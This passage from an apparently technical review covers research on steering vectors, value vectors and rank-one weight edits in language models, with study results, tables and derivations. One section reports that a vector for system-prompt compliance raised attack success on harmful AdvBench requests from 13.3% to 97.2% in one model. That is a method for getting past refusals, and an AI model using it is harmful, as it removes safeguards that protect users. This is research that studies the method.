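In the fifth category, style and format, steering could produce double spacing but often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

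Bas and Novak conclude that steering can adjust a model's internal dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. This fits the idea that a constant vector selects among things the model can already do. But a judge's score for agreeableness doesn't show what the model would give up to be agreeable, so it doesn't measure a disposition to make trade-offs.

Steered replies were also much less coherent than prompted ones (averaging 49.3 against about 88) and much less relevant to the question (44.0 against at least 78.6). These averages cover all trials, so they may include steering strengths far above the best one. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 and found that expression of the trait peaked at low to moderate strengths, while coherence fell steadily as strength increased.

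Bas and Novak found no relationship between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked ($r = -0.045$). This need not contradict Braun and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Bas and Novak used the raw size of the gap, while Braun's $d'$ divides it by the spread. A gap of 10 separates two groups well if each has a standard deviation of 2, but barely separates them if the standard deviation is 20. Bas and Novak also compared the gap with the final score, which may be high because the model already had the trait, whereas Braun measured the change from steering.

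In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested whether persona vectors work for 36 writing preferences in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They tuned the layer and strength for each preference and required an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100. Vectors for bullet points, formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the most effective in both models, while those for rhyme, screenplays and third-person narration were among the least effective. Rhyme is a poor fit for adding the same vector at every token because it matters mainly at the ends of lines, whereas a formal tone affects every sentence in much the same way.

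When the vectors were used for summaries and emails instead of the short questions they came from, many preferences became weaker, especially in summaries, although the tweet style became much stronger. This matters for monitoring as well as control, because a vector that doesn't capture a trait in a new kind of text may also fail to detect it there.

Combining two vectors lowered the average expression of each trait by between 15.7 and 40.1 points, depending on the model and the method. Two methods applied both vectors at full strength, sometimes at different layers, and the text often became incoherent. Others averaged the vectors, which weakened each one. With Qwen, the best compromise still lowered expression by 20.1 points and had an average coherence of 75.9. With four vectors, most methods expressed the traits weakly or not at all. Subbiah and colleagues didn't retune every combination,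 so these losses may be larger than necessary. But someone who wants a model to be both honest and kind would face the same problem, and would also have to find the right balance between the two.

### The cost in capability

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how much steering can change behaviour for a fixed loss of ability. Raj tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for early rewards, in four chat models of seven or eight billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj chose a layer using one set of questions, then looked for the steering strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering performance too far on three general benchmarks. Raj then tested that layer and strength on new questions. Steering each behaviour in both directions in each model gave 56 cases.

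| Allowed loss on each benchmark | Cases that used steering | Held up on new questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

In the other 32 cases at the one-point limit, no strength was both useful and acceptable, so the best choice was not to steer. Steering moved the behaviour in the intended direction on new questions in 23 of the remaining 24 cases, but only 9 stayed within the limit on all three benchmarks.

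The one-point limit is very strict, because Raj required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy to stay within it. If steering corrected 45 answers on a 1,500-question benchmark and made 45 others wrong, accuracy would stay the same, but the lower end of the interval would be more than one point below zero and the setting would fail. Raj therefore warns that some of the failures at this limit may reflect statistical uncertainty. The results at the three-point limit are a better guide to how much steering reduces accuracy.

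On new questions, steering moved the average probability of the target answer by 12.4 percentage points. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did vectors made after randomly swapping the labels within pairs. Random vectors that disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did also did not change the target behaviour.

But the three benchmarks didn't capture all the damage. With the settings chosen at the three-point limit, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10.2 points, though the test had only 64 problems and the fall was statistically significant in just 14 of the 56 cases. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and stronger steering made this worse.

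Raj then had the models answer 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. Another model scored the replies from 0 to 4 without being told which had been steered. The table shows the average scores.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Not steered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

When Raj steered in both directions, only sycophancy changed as intended. Hallucination rose either way, perhaps because any strong steering makes a model less accurate. Other researchers found that harmful actions also became more common whether they added or subtracted a vector. Testing a vector in only one direction can therefore make it seem to control a behaviour when it only disrupts the model.

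Sycophancy vectors also transferred between subjects, but with a smaller effect. When Raj made vectors from questions about politics and tested them on questions about language research, or the reverse, behaviour moved in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases. Among the nine cases with a clear effect on the original subject, the median case kept 46.5% of that effect on the other subject.

### Steering and prompting

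If the aim is only to change what a model writes, prompting is often better than steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on two Gemma 2 models. Each method had to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to ordinary instructions. A judge gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. A zero on any of them makes the overall score zero, so a method can't succeed by forcing in the concept and ignoring the instruction.

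Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. The only competitive steering method was a new one from Wu and colleagues, which trains a single vector both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. Yet the difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts in text. A direction can therefore be good for reading a model's hidden states but not for changing its behaviour, which makes monitoring a more promising use of persona vectors than control.

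Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to describe each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, did poorly in AxBench. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the poor results were partly due to how directions were chosen and labelled. They matched directions to the topic tags on Stack Exchange forum posts, then chose a strength for each. The best matches steered almost as well as fine-tuning with LoRA, but not as well as prompting. They selected directions partly by a measure that predicts how well a direction steers, so the result applies to favourable concepts rather than to any concept one might want.

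Jørgensen and Hansen point out that comparing steering with prompting may be unfair to steering, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. This doesn't matter to someone who just wants a reply about baseball, but it matters more for values, because prompting a model to value honesty may only get it to play an honest character. Prompting's higher score in AxBench is therefore no evidence that prompts change values more faithfully than vectors do.

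### Resistance to steering

Some traits are hard to steer even when others in the same model are easy to steer. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used persona vectors to examine which traits come naturally to open-weight models and which the models resist. For some traits, the standard method failed to produce a usable vector. A vector from a related, fine-tuned version of the model could still produce the trait in the original model, so the original was capable of it. Steerable traits also interfered with one another when combined in pairs, while traits that came naturally were more stable. The paper therefore rejects the view that a vector works like a slider that turns a trait up or down.

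When models still refused under these transferred vectors, the refusals arose in their chain-of-thought reasoning, the text a model writes before its final answer. Reasoning may help a model resist a vector because each sentence it writes becomes part of the input for what follows, so a single sentence expressing doubt could influence all the later text.

In the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, the vector's contribution stays constant while the evidence in the text accumulates. In the made-up case from earlier, 16 examples of the opposite behaviour would cancel the vector if each counted as much as an example of the steered behaviour. A user who kept pressing a model steered towards honesty to lie might therefore gradually make it less honest. But the model's own honest replies would also become part of the conversation, and they might strengthen the steering effect instead. Tan,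 Braun, Raj and Subbiah and their colleagues all scored single answers or replies, so their results don't show which happens over a long conversation.

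## Experiments on steering values

Most steering experiments target behaviours such as sycophancy or refusal. Five studies from 2026 target values instead, usually the ones on Schwartz's list. They cover how the vectors for different values are related, whether steering one value disturbs others, and what a steered model does in dilemmas where values conflict.

### Twenty vectors on a circle

A vector that reliably makes a model choose answers favoring power might act on the model's representation of power, or it might exploit a quirk of the test. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities by making vectors for many values. If the vectors act on representations of values, those for power and achievement should be similar, and those for power and universalism should point in opposing directions, as they do on Schwartz's circle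 of values.

The researchers used a finer version of the theory with 20 values and built a dataset of 26,428 examples. Each example has a question, a positive answer that expresses the value and a negative answer that doesn't. Nearly all the examples come from a collection of arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values. The researchers turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used its supporting premise as the positive answer. A Gemma model wrote the negative answer, for instance by objecting that the policy would cost too much or backfire. They then sampled 200 pairs of answers for each value, using 90% to make the vectors and 10% to test them.

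To compare the vectors, they subtract the average of all 20 from each one. This removes whatever the vectors have in common, such as the difference between a person's argument and a model's objection. They then compute the cosine similarity of each of the 190 pairs of vectors and compare it with the similarity that the circle predicts,

$$T_{ij} = \cos(18^\circ \times k_{ij}),$$

where $k_{ij}$ is the number of steps between values $i$ and $j$ around the circle. The predicted similarity is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual similarities.

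The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B. The base version only continues text, while the instruction-tuned version was trained further as an assistant. The last column shows, in percentage points, how much more often the base model chose the answer expressing the target value.

| Method | Vector comes from | Match to circle, base | Match to circle, instruction-tuned | Gain on target value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
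| Sparse features | hidden states | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Difference of means | hidden states | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| Rotation | hidden states | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| Curved path | hidden states | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| Preference training | outputs | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| Direct optimisation | outputs | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| One training step | outputs | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |
| Unsteered hidden states | – | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |

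The sparse-feature method takes the difference of means among the directions of a sparse autoencoder. The rotation and curved-path methods don't add a fixed vector, so Abootorabi and colleagues represented each by the average shift it produces.

These results partly favour simple vectors. A difference-of-means vector depends on where the model places the examples, so it inherits relations among values that the model has learned. A vector optimised on outputs only has to make the right answers more likely. In Qwen, the optimised vectors steered their target values about as well as the difference-of-means vectors, so a success rate on one value can't distinguish the two kinds. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the difference of means gained 17.6 points, while the three output-based methods, whose vectors did not reflect the circle, gained only 6.0 to 7.5.

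Part of the match may come from the labels. A single argument can have several labels, and neighbouring values probably occur together more often than opposing ones, so their vectors would be similar because they share examples. When Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis on a sample in which about half the examples had only one label, the score for the difference of means fell from 0.46 to 0.32. The score for unsteered hidden states also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, and they attribute both declines to the different sample. But shared examples would have inflated both original scores. Shared examples can't explain the whole match, since the optimised vectors used the same examples and still didn't match the circle. Paraphrasing all the questions and answers also left the score for the difference of means at 0.46.

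*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found a circular arrangement of values in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The group, which also produced Value Portrait, made two vectors for each of Schwartz's ten basic values. The system prompt told the model that it held the value for the "prompted" vector, and was empty for the "intrinsic" vector. The model answered real user queries from a set of 26,334, and GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value. Each vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets of replies.

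For each value, Han and colleagues then found the main direction shared by the prompted and intrinsic vectors. They plotted the ten shared directions in the plane that captures most of their variation (72.5%), and values from the same part of Schwartz's circle clustered together. The directions in which the two vectors differ did not form this circle.

The shared directions may partly reflect subject matter, because the replies that express a value and those that don't can answer different questions. In the example for achievement, the reply that expresses the value answers "How can I increase my salary?", while the other advises someone who wants to stop measuring their worth by productivity. If conversations about careers differ consistently from conversations about family, the vectors could pick up that difference as well.

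Even a perfect circle would describe only the vectors' directions. In the poem example, a vector could point exactly along the direction for honesty and still not change how much kindness the model gives up for more honesty.

### Whether one agent should fit the circle

Schwartz's circle summarises differences between people. Those who rate power as especially important tend to rate universalism lower. But a pattern across people need not hold within one person. Fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones, even though any one typist makes more when speeding up. Similarly, a politician who comes to care more about poverty may also come to want power more.

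A base model has learned from the writing of many people, so it may represent how values go together in a population. That would be knowledge about people rather than values of its own. The effect of size fits this explanation, since larger models have learned more. The score for the difference of means rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) to 0.46 in the one with 9 billion.

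This affects how we should interpret the decline from 0.46 to 0.24 after instruction tuning. Abootorabi and colleagues call it "value geometry drift" and suspect that this training conflicts with rich representations of values. But instruction tuning also teaches a model to act as a single character, an assistant, whose priorities don't have to follow the pattern found across a whole population. The scores fit both explanations. An assistant devoted to honesty and strongly deferential to rules might match the circle poorly and still be exactly what its developers wanted.

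Some of the circle's conflicts apply to individuals, such as the one between power and other people's welfare. If a vector strengthened a model's preference for both dominating people and protecting them, that would need explaining. However, a vector could fail to reproduce most of the 190 similarities and still be faithful. As Abootorabi and colleagues acknowledge, even human questionnaires recover the circle only approximately. It would be fairer to judge a vector against the value profile of the agent the developers have in mind, but none of the five studies specified such a profile for a model.

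### Side effects on other values

Abootorabi and colleagues also measured how steering towards one value affects the others. They steered towards each of the 20 values and tested the model on the other 19, which gives 380 effects. Some vectors have strong effects on every test, and some tests are easy to improve on with any vector. To correct for both, they subtracted each vector's average effect and each test's average improvement.

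They then checked whether the remaining effects shrank with distance around the circle. For the four methods based on hidden states, the correlation between closeness and effect was between 0.33 and 0.83 in Qwen and between 0.43 and 0.99 in Llama. For the output-based methods, it was at most 0.20 in Qwen and negative in Llama. So steering with a simple vector helped neighbouring values more than opposing ones, as the circle predicts.

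Abootorabi and colleagues describe this as raising compatible values and suppressing opposing ones. But because the average change is subtracted, a "suppressed" value can be one that rose by less than average. Suppose steering towards power raised achievement by 10 points and universalism by 2, with an average rise of 6. Achievement would score +4 and universalism −4, although both rose. All the values could easily rise together here, because the negative answers are often objections. A vector made from them may partly encode agreement with arguments in general, which would improve the results for every value.

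Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) encountered a severe form of the same problem in *VIAS*, where they made vectors for 21 workplace values, such as integrity, innovation and confidentiality. In their first method, they had a model write two replies to each workplace scenario, one upholding all the relevant values and the other violating all of them. They then averaged the differences over the scenarios relevant to each value. The vectors for different values had an average cosine similarity of between 0.91 and 0.94 in the three models tested, so they were in effect all the same vector for compliance.

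The researchers' alternative, value-isolating steering, changes one value at a time. It pairs replies to two prompts, one that lists all the values relevant to a scenario and one that omits only the target value. They keep a pair only if a judge model rates the first reply as complying with the target value and the second as not complying, and rates both as complying with at least half of the remaining values. For Qwen2.5-7B, only 384 of about 2,965 pairs pass this filter, or roughly 18 per value.

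The new vectors overlapped much less. Their average absolute cosine similarity was about 0.1 in Qwen and Mistral and 0.45 in Phi-3.5-mini. Some of this decline may be noise, because an average of 18 differences between long replies can be very noisy, and random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles.

Making the vectors less similar didn't give Mittal and colleagues separate control of each value. They steered towards each value on 16 scenarios and divided the average change in compliance with the target value by the average size of the change in compliance with the other values. A selective vector would give a ratio well above 1. The ratios were −0.53 in Qwen, −0.14 in Mistral and 0.45 in Phi, so steering towards a value made Qwen and Mistral comply with it less often on average.

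Nevertheless, the method improved overall compliance. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the judge found that a reply complied with every relevant value.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.8 | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| Prompt listing the values | 67.4 | 72.1 | 60.5 |
| Value-isolating vector | 62.4 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| Vector and prompt | 69.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |

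The improvement over prompting alone wasn't statistically significant in Qwen or Mistral. In Phi it was much larger, but it depended on the layer.

The vector in the table is an average over all the pairs for all 21 values, and Mittal and colleagues add the same one in every scenario. When they combined only the vectors for the values relevant to a scenario, compliance was lower in all three models (although this version also weighted the vectors differently). The gains therefore seem to come from a general change in the replies rather than from steering toward specific values. The judge counts a value as failed if the reply doesn't address it, so a vector that makes replies more thorough would also raise the score.

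Vectors made with instructions also seem to have the side effect of making models more likely to do what a system prompt says. Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector for each of ten values from the prompted one. The differences were similar, with an average cosine of 0.476, even though the values were as different as power and benevolence. They suspected that the common part was a tendency to follow system prompts. To test this, they added the average difference while giving models harmful requests and system prompts that encouraged compliance. The attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of such requests, rose from 13.3% to 97.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 27.0% to 89.0% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

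A vector made by telling a model to value benevolence may therefore also make the model more obedient, including to people who want to misuse it. The same could be true of persona vectors, which researchers also make with instructions. Han and colleagues found that their prompted vector for power had a cosine similarity of 0.23 with a persona vector for altruism, compared with 0.03 for their intrinsic vector for power. Power and altruism have little in common, so the similarity probably arises because both vectors contain a response to instructions. An edit that also made the model more obedient would fail the side-effects test, and ordinary questions about kindness wouldn't reveal the problem.

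### From questionnaires to free text

Both kinds of vector worked well across languages. Han and colleagues made them from English replies and tested them on Schwartz's questionnaires in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. On a six-point scale, steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards a value raised its score for that value by an average of 1.74 points with intrinsic vectors and 2.21 with prompted ones.

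The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. GPT-4o scored these answers from 0 to 10, and the average increases were 0.98 and 1.04. Prompted vectors moved the multiple-choice score by 44% of its range but the free-text score by only 10%. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, and Han and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on the questionnaires. Still, we'd expect this gap if part of the effect is on how a model rates statements about values and not on the values its writing expresses.

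Steering with prompted vectors also led to more words that name the value. Replies steered towards achievement with a prompted vector often used "achievement", "growth" and "goals", while those steered with an intrinsic vector used "work", "project" and "high". A judge scoring replies for achievement could easily rate the first kind higher because of its vocabulary.

Han and colleagues also wrote 2,973 dilemmas. In one, a team leader named Emily must decide whether to ask Jake, who is having trouble at home, to work overtime before a deadline. Without steering, the model's advice is to talk to Jake, offer flexible hours and perhaps extend the deadline. With steering towards benevolence, its advice is that Emily should not ask Jake to work extra hours. This is a definite answer to the dilemma, but the judge was asked which reply expressed benevolence more strongly, so a reply that gave the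 unsteered advice more warmly could also have won.

### Dilemmas and trade-offs

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) makes the most thorough use of conflicting values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh wanted a model's advice to reflect the priorities of the person asking. To get realistic priorities, they had 959 Americans fill in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, then selected 152 profiles that differed as much as possible. A language model wrote 1,501 scenarios, each a first-person story that puts two values in conflict and ends with a request for advice.

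For each scenario, a classifier scores the relevance of each of 19 values as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this by the user's score for the value, which measures how much more or less the user cares about it than about the average value, then steers towards the two values with the highest products. Suppose a user's scores are 1.5 for power, 0.8 for security and −0.5 for benevolence, and the scenario's relevance scores are 0.5, 1 and 1. The products are 0.75, 0.8 and −0.5, so the system steers towards security and power.

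Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared three ways of steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One added a steering vector for each of the two values, another named the values in the prompt, and the third used LoRA adapters, each of which they had trained to prefer replies expressing one value. GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly each reply expressed each value. The main measure was the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's priorities, over the values relevant to the scenario. GPT-4o also scored the reasoning from 1 to 5.

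| Condition | Agreement with user's ranking | Logical quality |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| User's demographics in prompt | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| User's full value profile in prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Steering vectors | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Adapters | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Steering vectors and targeted prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Adapters and targeted prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

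On their own, the vectors were worse than the targeted prompt on both measures. They lowered logical quality by about half a point, while the prompt lowered it by less than a fifth of a point. The comparison is slightly unfair to the vectors, because the prompt also named up to two values that the user considers unimportant. Adding vectors to the prompt raised agreement by a further 0.106, so they had some effect that the prompt didn't, but they also lowered quality by another 0.65.

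Human readers rated the reasoning higher than GPT-4o did, giving replies from the adapters and prompt together an average of 3.88, compared with GPT-4o's 3.41. The readers didn't rate replies from steering vectors. They also noticed a smaller change in values than the table might suggest. On a six-point scale, they rated the target values only 0.19 higher in replies from the targeted prompt than in unpersonalised ones.

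The results were weakest for users whose top priority was a self-enhancement value, such as power or achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that the model is harder to steer toward these values because developers have trained it to be cautious and prosocial. But when the researchers grouped users by top priority, the group with the lowest final score gained more than the group with the highest. With adapters and the prompt, agreement rose from −0.04 to 0.41 in the lowest-scoring group and from 0.24 to 0.61 in the highest-scoring group. Han and colleagues similarly found that steering had a larger effect on values the model initially expressed weakly. The self-enhancement values may therefore be no harder to move, and may end up lower mainly because they start lower.

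This study gives better evidence about trade-offs than questionnaires do, because every scenario contains a conflict. But it measures how strongly a reply expresses each value, not which option it recommends. A reply could praise a user's ambition and then recommend turning down the promotion. The model also didn't have to weigh the values itself, because Poole and Jahanbakhsh used the classifier and the user's profile to do that and applied a different pair of vectors for each question. A single constant shift would have to work without the classifier, the profile or vectors chosen for each question.

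An additive edit to a model's values would have to combine values that conflict, and adding vectors is a crude way to do this. Poole and Jahanbakhsh limited themselves to two vectors because adding more tended to dilute each one's effect and make the text less coherent. They warn that vectors for values in tension may partly cancel. If the vectors for honesty and kindness were exactly opposite and equally long, adding both would leave the model unchanged, even though a model could come to care more about both by being more willing to give up other things, such as brevity, for either.

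### Honesty against other values

Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, tested generalization further from the training data. The method trains a rotation inside some of the model's weight matrices, so it isn't an additive edit. A single setting steers the model towards honesty or dishonesty. The training data are 800 pairs of short prompts that differ only in whether they describe the model as honest or dishonest. They include no dilemmas and no labels for which replies are better.

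Clark then tested the model on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas in which it had to answer yes or no to a proposed action. In Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, steering changed 29.9% of the answers on questions involving honesty, and only 1.9% changed in the wrong direction. Telling the model to be honest or dishonest changed 10.0%. These results are good evidence that the steering generalizes, because the dilemmas look nothing like the training prompts, and in them honesty competes with considerations such as self-interest and loyalty.

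The side effects were larger than the intended effect. Clark included control questions about arithmetic and arbitrary preferences, such as a favourite colour, which honesty shouldn't affect. Steering with the trained rotation changed 47.0% of these answers, compared with 13.4% for the prompts. Control answers changed 1.6 times as often as answers about honesty with the rotation, and 1.3 times as often with the prompts. The rotation was therefore stronger than the prompts but not more selective.

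An example run on another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, suggests what may have happened. Clark reports that steering the model towards honesty raised its log-odds for a given answer from 0.0 to 0.6 on questions about honesty, from 0.1 to 0.7 on arithmetic, and from 1.8 to 3.0 on arbitrary preferences. The increase was at least as large where honesty had no bearing on the answer as where it did. The same happened with the constant shift in the poem example, so a trained and more flexible edit can evidently behave like a constant shift.

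For comparison, Clark tried fixed steering vectors, which changed no answers in Gemma-3-1B. The vectors were probably too weak, or applied at a layer where they had little effect, because they didn't change even the answers about favourite colours, which a strong enough vector should do even if poorly aimed. The result therefore doesn't show that constant vectors can't affect answers to moral dilemmas.

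How well the rotation worked depended on the model and on the random starting point of training. It worked on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B only after a search for suitable settings, and on Llama-3.1-8B simple prompting still did better by Clark's overall score.

### From answers to actions

A model that gives honest advice may still act dishonestly when it has something to gain. Only Han and colleagues came close to testing this, by steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while it played MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based adventure games in which players can often get ahead by seeking power or harming others. The table shows how the model's scores changed from those it got without steering.

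| Vector | Power-seeking | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|
| Power, prompted | +11.3% | +12.3% |
| Power, intrinsic | +6.6% | +9.0% |
| Benevolence, prompted | −3.1% | −7.5% |
| Benevolence, intrinsic | −3.2% | −9.8% |

All eight changes are in the expected direction, even though the vectors came from ordinary chat replies and were tested on a new kind of task. This is the strongest evidence in the five studies that a value vector can affect choices as well as words. The effects on power and benevolence are opposite, so the vectors are unlikely to have merely disrupted the model, as some vectors do when they increase harmful actions whichever direction they are applied in.

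The changes are small, and they don't reveal an exchange rate. A model could commit 9.8% fewer violations because it now gives more weight to other people's welfare, or because a constant push against harmful options changes its choice whenever the options are nearly equal. As in the poem example, the difference would show at high stakes, where a constant push stops mattering. Sorting the choices by how many points each harmful option offers would help distinguish the two explanations.

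None of the five studies tested a steered model on long agentic tasks, where it takes hundreds of actions towards a goal and chooses each one based on earlier results. Apart from the games, every test consisted of single replies, answers or ratings. None of the researchers had a user argue with a steered model for twenty turns, or checked whether an agent steered towards honesty still reports its mistakes after hours of work.

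Steering could work better or worse on long tasks than in single replies. A model steered to be slightly more honest in each choice might avoid a first small lie that would have required others. But the vector also acts on every token, including arithmetic and code unrelated to honesty, and the side effects could accumulate.

One experiment could test trade-offs and persistence together. An agent could spend two hundred steps arranging the sale of a laptop, then discover that the battery is worn. Researchers could vary the cost of the fault and when the agent discovers it, to measure how much the agent will give up to be honest and whether that amount is the same at step 10 as at step 200.

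## Rank-one changes to the weights

A rank-one edit shifts different inputs by different amounts, so it can do some things that a constant shift can't. Researchers developed these edits mainly to change facts a model has learned, such as which city the Space Needle is in. The edits' successes and failures with facts suggest what might happen with values.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They added noise to the embeddings of a subject's name, so that the model tended to stop giving the right answer, and then restored one hidden state at a time to see which ones brought it back. Restoring states in the middle layers at the last token of the name had a large effect, most of which passed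 through the MLP.

An MLP has two weight matrices with a nonlinearity between them. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, $W$, as a memory. The first half of the MLP produces a vector $k$, the key, which identifies the subject. $W$ turns the key into an output $Wk$, which carries what the model recalls about that subject. (Computer scientists call this output a "value", but it has nothing to do with what a model values.)

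Let the columns of $K$ be the keys the layer already stores and the columns of $V$ the outputs that go with them. Meng and colleagues assume that $W$ minimises the squared error $\|WK-V\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$WC = VK^\top, \qquad C = KK^\top.$$

They estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes a key $k_*$ and a new output $v_*$. The key is an average of the keys that the model computes at the last token of "Space Needle" after various random openings. Gradient descent finds the output, a vector that makes "Paris" the likely answer, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The last step is to find a matrix $\hat W$ that fits the old pairs as well as possible and stores the new pair exactly:

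$$\text{minimise } \|\hat WK - V\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat Wk_* = v_*.$$

With a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers, the condition for a minimum is $\hat WC = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$. Subtracting the equation for $W$ leaves $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, so

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

This is a rank-one edit. For any key $k$, it changes the layer's output by

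$$(\hat W - W)k = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*).$$

The vector on the right is the same for every input. The fraction in front is 1 for the edited key, and for any other key it depends on how that key overlaps with $k_*$. The matrix $C^{-1}$ discounts overlap in directions that many keys share. Suppose keys have two dimensions, $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and $k_* = (1, 1)$. The edit then adds 20% of the vector to the output for the key $(1, 0)$, which overlaps with $k_*$ only in the common direction. It adds 80% for $(0, 1)$ and subtracts 80% for $(0, -1)$.

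ROME also solves a problem much like optimal transport. Because $W$ is already the best fit to the old pairs, any other matrix $\hat W$ adds an error of $\|(\hat W-W)K\|^2$, the total squared distance the old outputs move. ROME minimises this distance while fixing the destination of a single point, whereas optimal transport fixes the destination of a whole distribution.

To test the method, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to edit into a model. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and how often it still gave the true answer the higher probability for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

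| Method | New answer, original wording | New answer, paraphrases | True answer, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with small changes only | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

These results are impressive for an edit computed with a formula. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model credited him with inventing a vaccine but still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer, as it had before the edit.

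### A shear can change an exchange rate

ROME reads a key and writes to the residual stream, which are different spaces. The geometry is easier to see when an edit reads and writes the same hidden state:

$$T(h) = h + (a^\top h)\,u = (I + ua^\top)\,h.$$

Every point moves along $u$, by an amount proportional to its position along $a$. When $u$ and $a$ are at right angles, the change is a shear, like pushing the top of a deck of cards sideways. Otherwise it also stretches or squeezes the cloud of points along $u$.

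If the cloud has mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the mean moves by $(a^\top m)u$ and the new covariance is

$$\Sigma' = \Sigma + uc^\top + cu^\top, \qquad c = \Sigma a + \tfrac12(a^\top\Sigma a)\,u.$$

A rank-one edit changes the covariance by a matrix of rank at most two. This is a small improvement on a constant shift, which doesn't change the covariance at all. The variance in every direction orthogonal to $u$ stays the same, and in a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states, those directions span 4,095 dimensions.

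By Brenier's theorem, a linear map is optimal only if its matrix is symmetric and positive semidefinite. The matrix $I + ua^\top$ is symmetric only if $a$ is parallel to $u$, and it is then positive semidefinite only if $1 + a^\top u$ is at least zero. So the only optimal rank-one edits stretch or shrink the cloud of points along a single direction without flipping it over, which rules out shears. For example, if the points follow a two-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, adding each point's second coordinate to its first moves the points by a mean squared distance of 1. The optimal map to the same distribution moves them by 0.53.

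This doesn't count against shears, as the poem example shows. In that example the model computes $z = a - 2k$, where $a$ is the honesty at stake and $k$ is the kindness, and the aim is to double the weight on honesty. If the hidden state holds $a$ and $k$ as separate coordinates, an edit can double $a$ by reading its coordinate and writing back to it, and this edit is an optimal map. If the model has already computed $z$ and stored it in its own coordinate, the edit has to read $a$ and write to $z$. That edit is a shear and isn't optimal, but it adds the required 3, 1, 6 and 0 to the four scores. Both edits change the exchange rate between honesty and kindness, which no constant shift could do with a linear read-out.

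More generally, suppose later layers compute a score $r\cdot h$. After the edit, the score is

$$r\cdot T(h) = \big(r + (r\cdot u)\,a\big)\cdot h,$$

so the weights have changed by a multiple of $a$. With a suitable $a$, one edit can turn any linear score into any other. The limit appears when a model uses several scores, for instance one for whether to mention a worn battery and one for how bluntly to put it. Every score changes by a multiple of the same $a$. One edit therefore can't raise only the weight on honesty in the first decision and only the weight on kindness in the second.

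### Finding a key for a value

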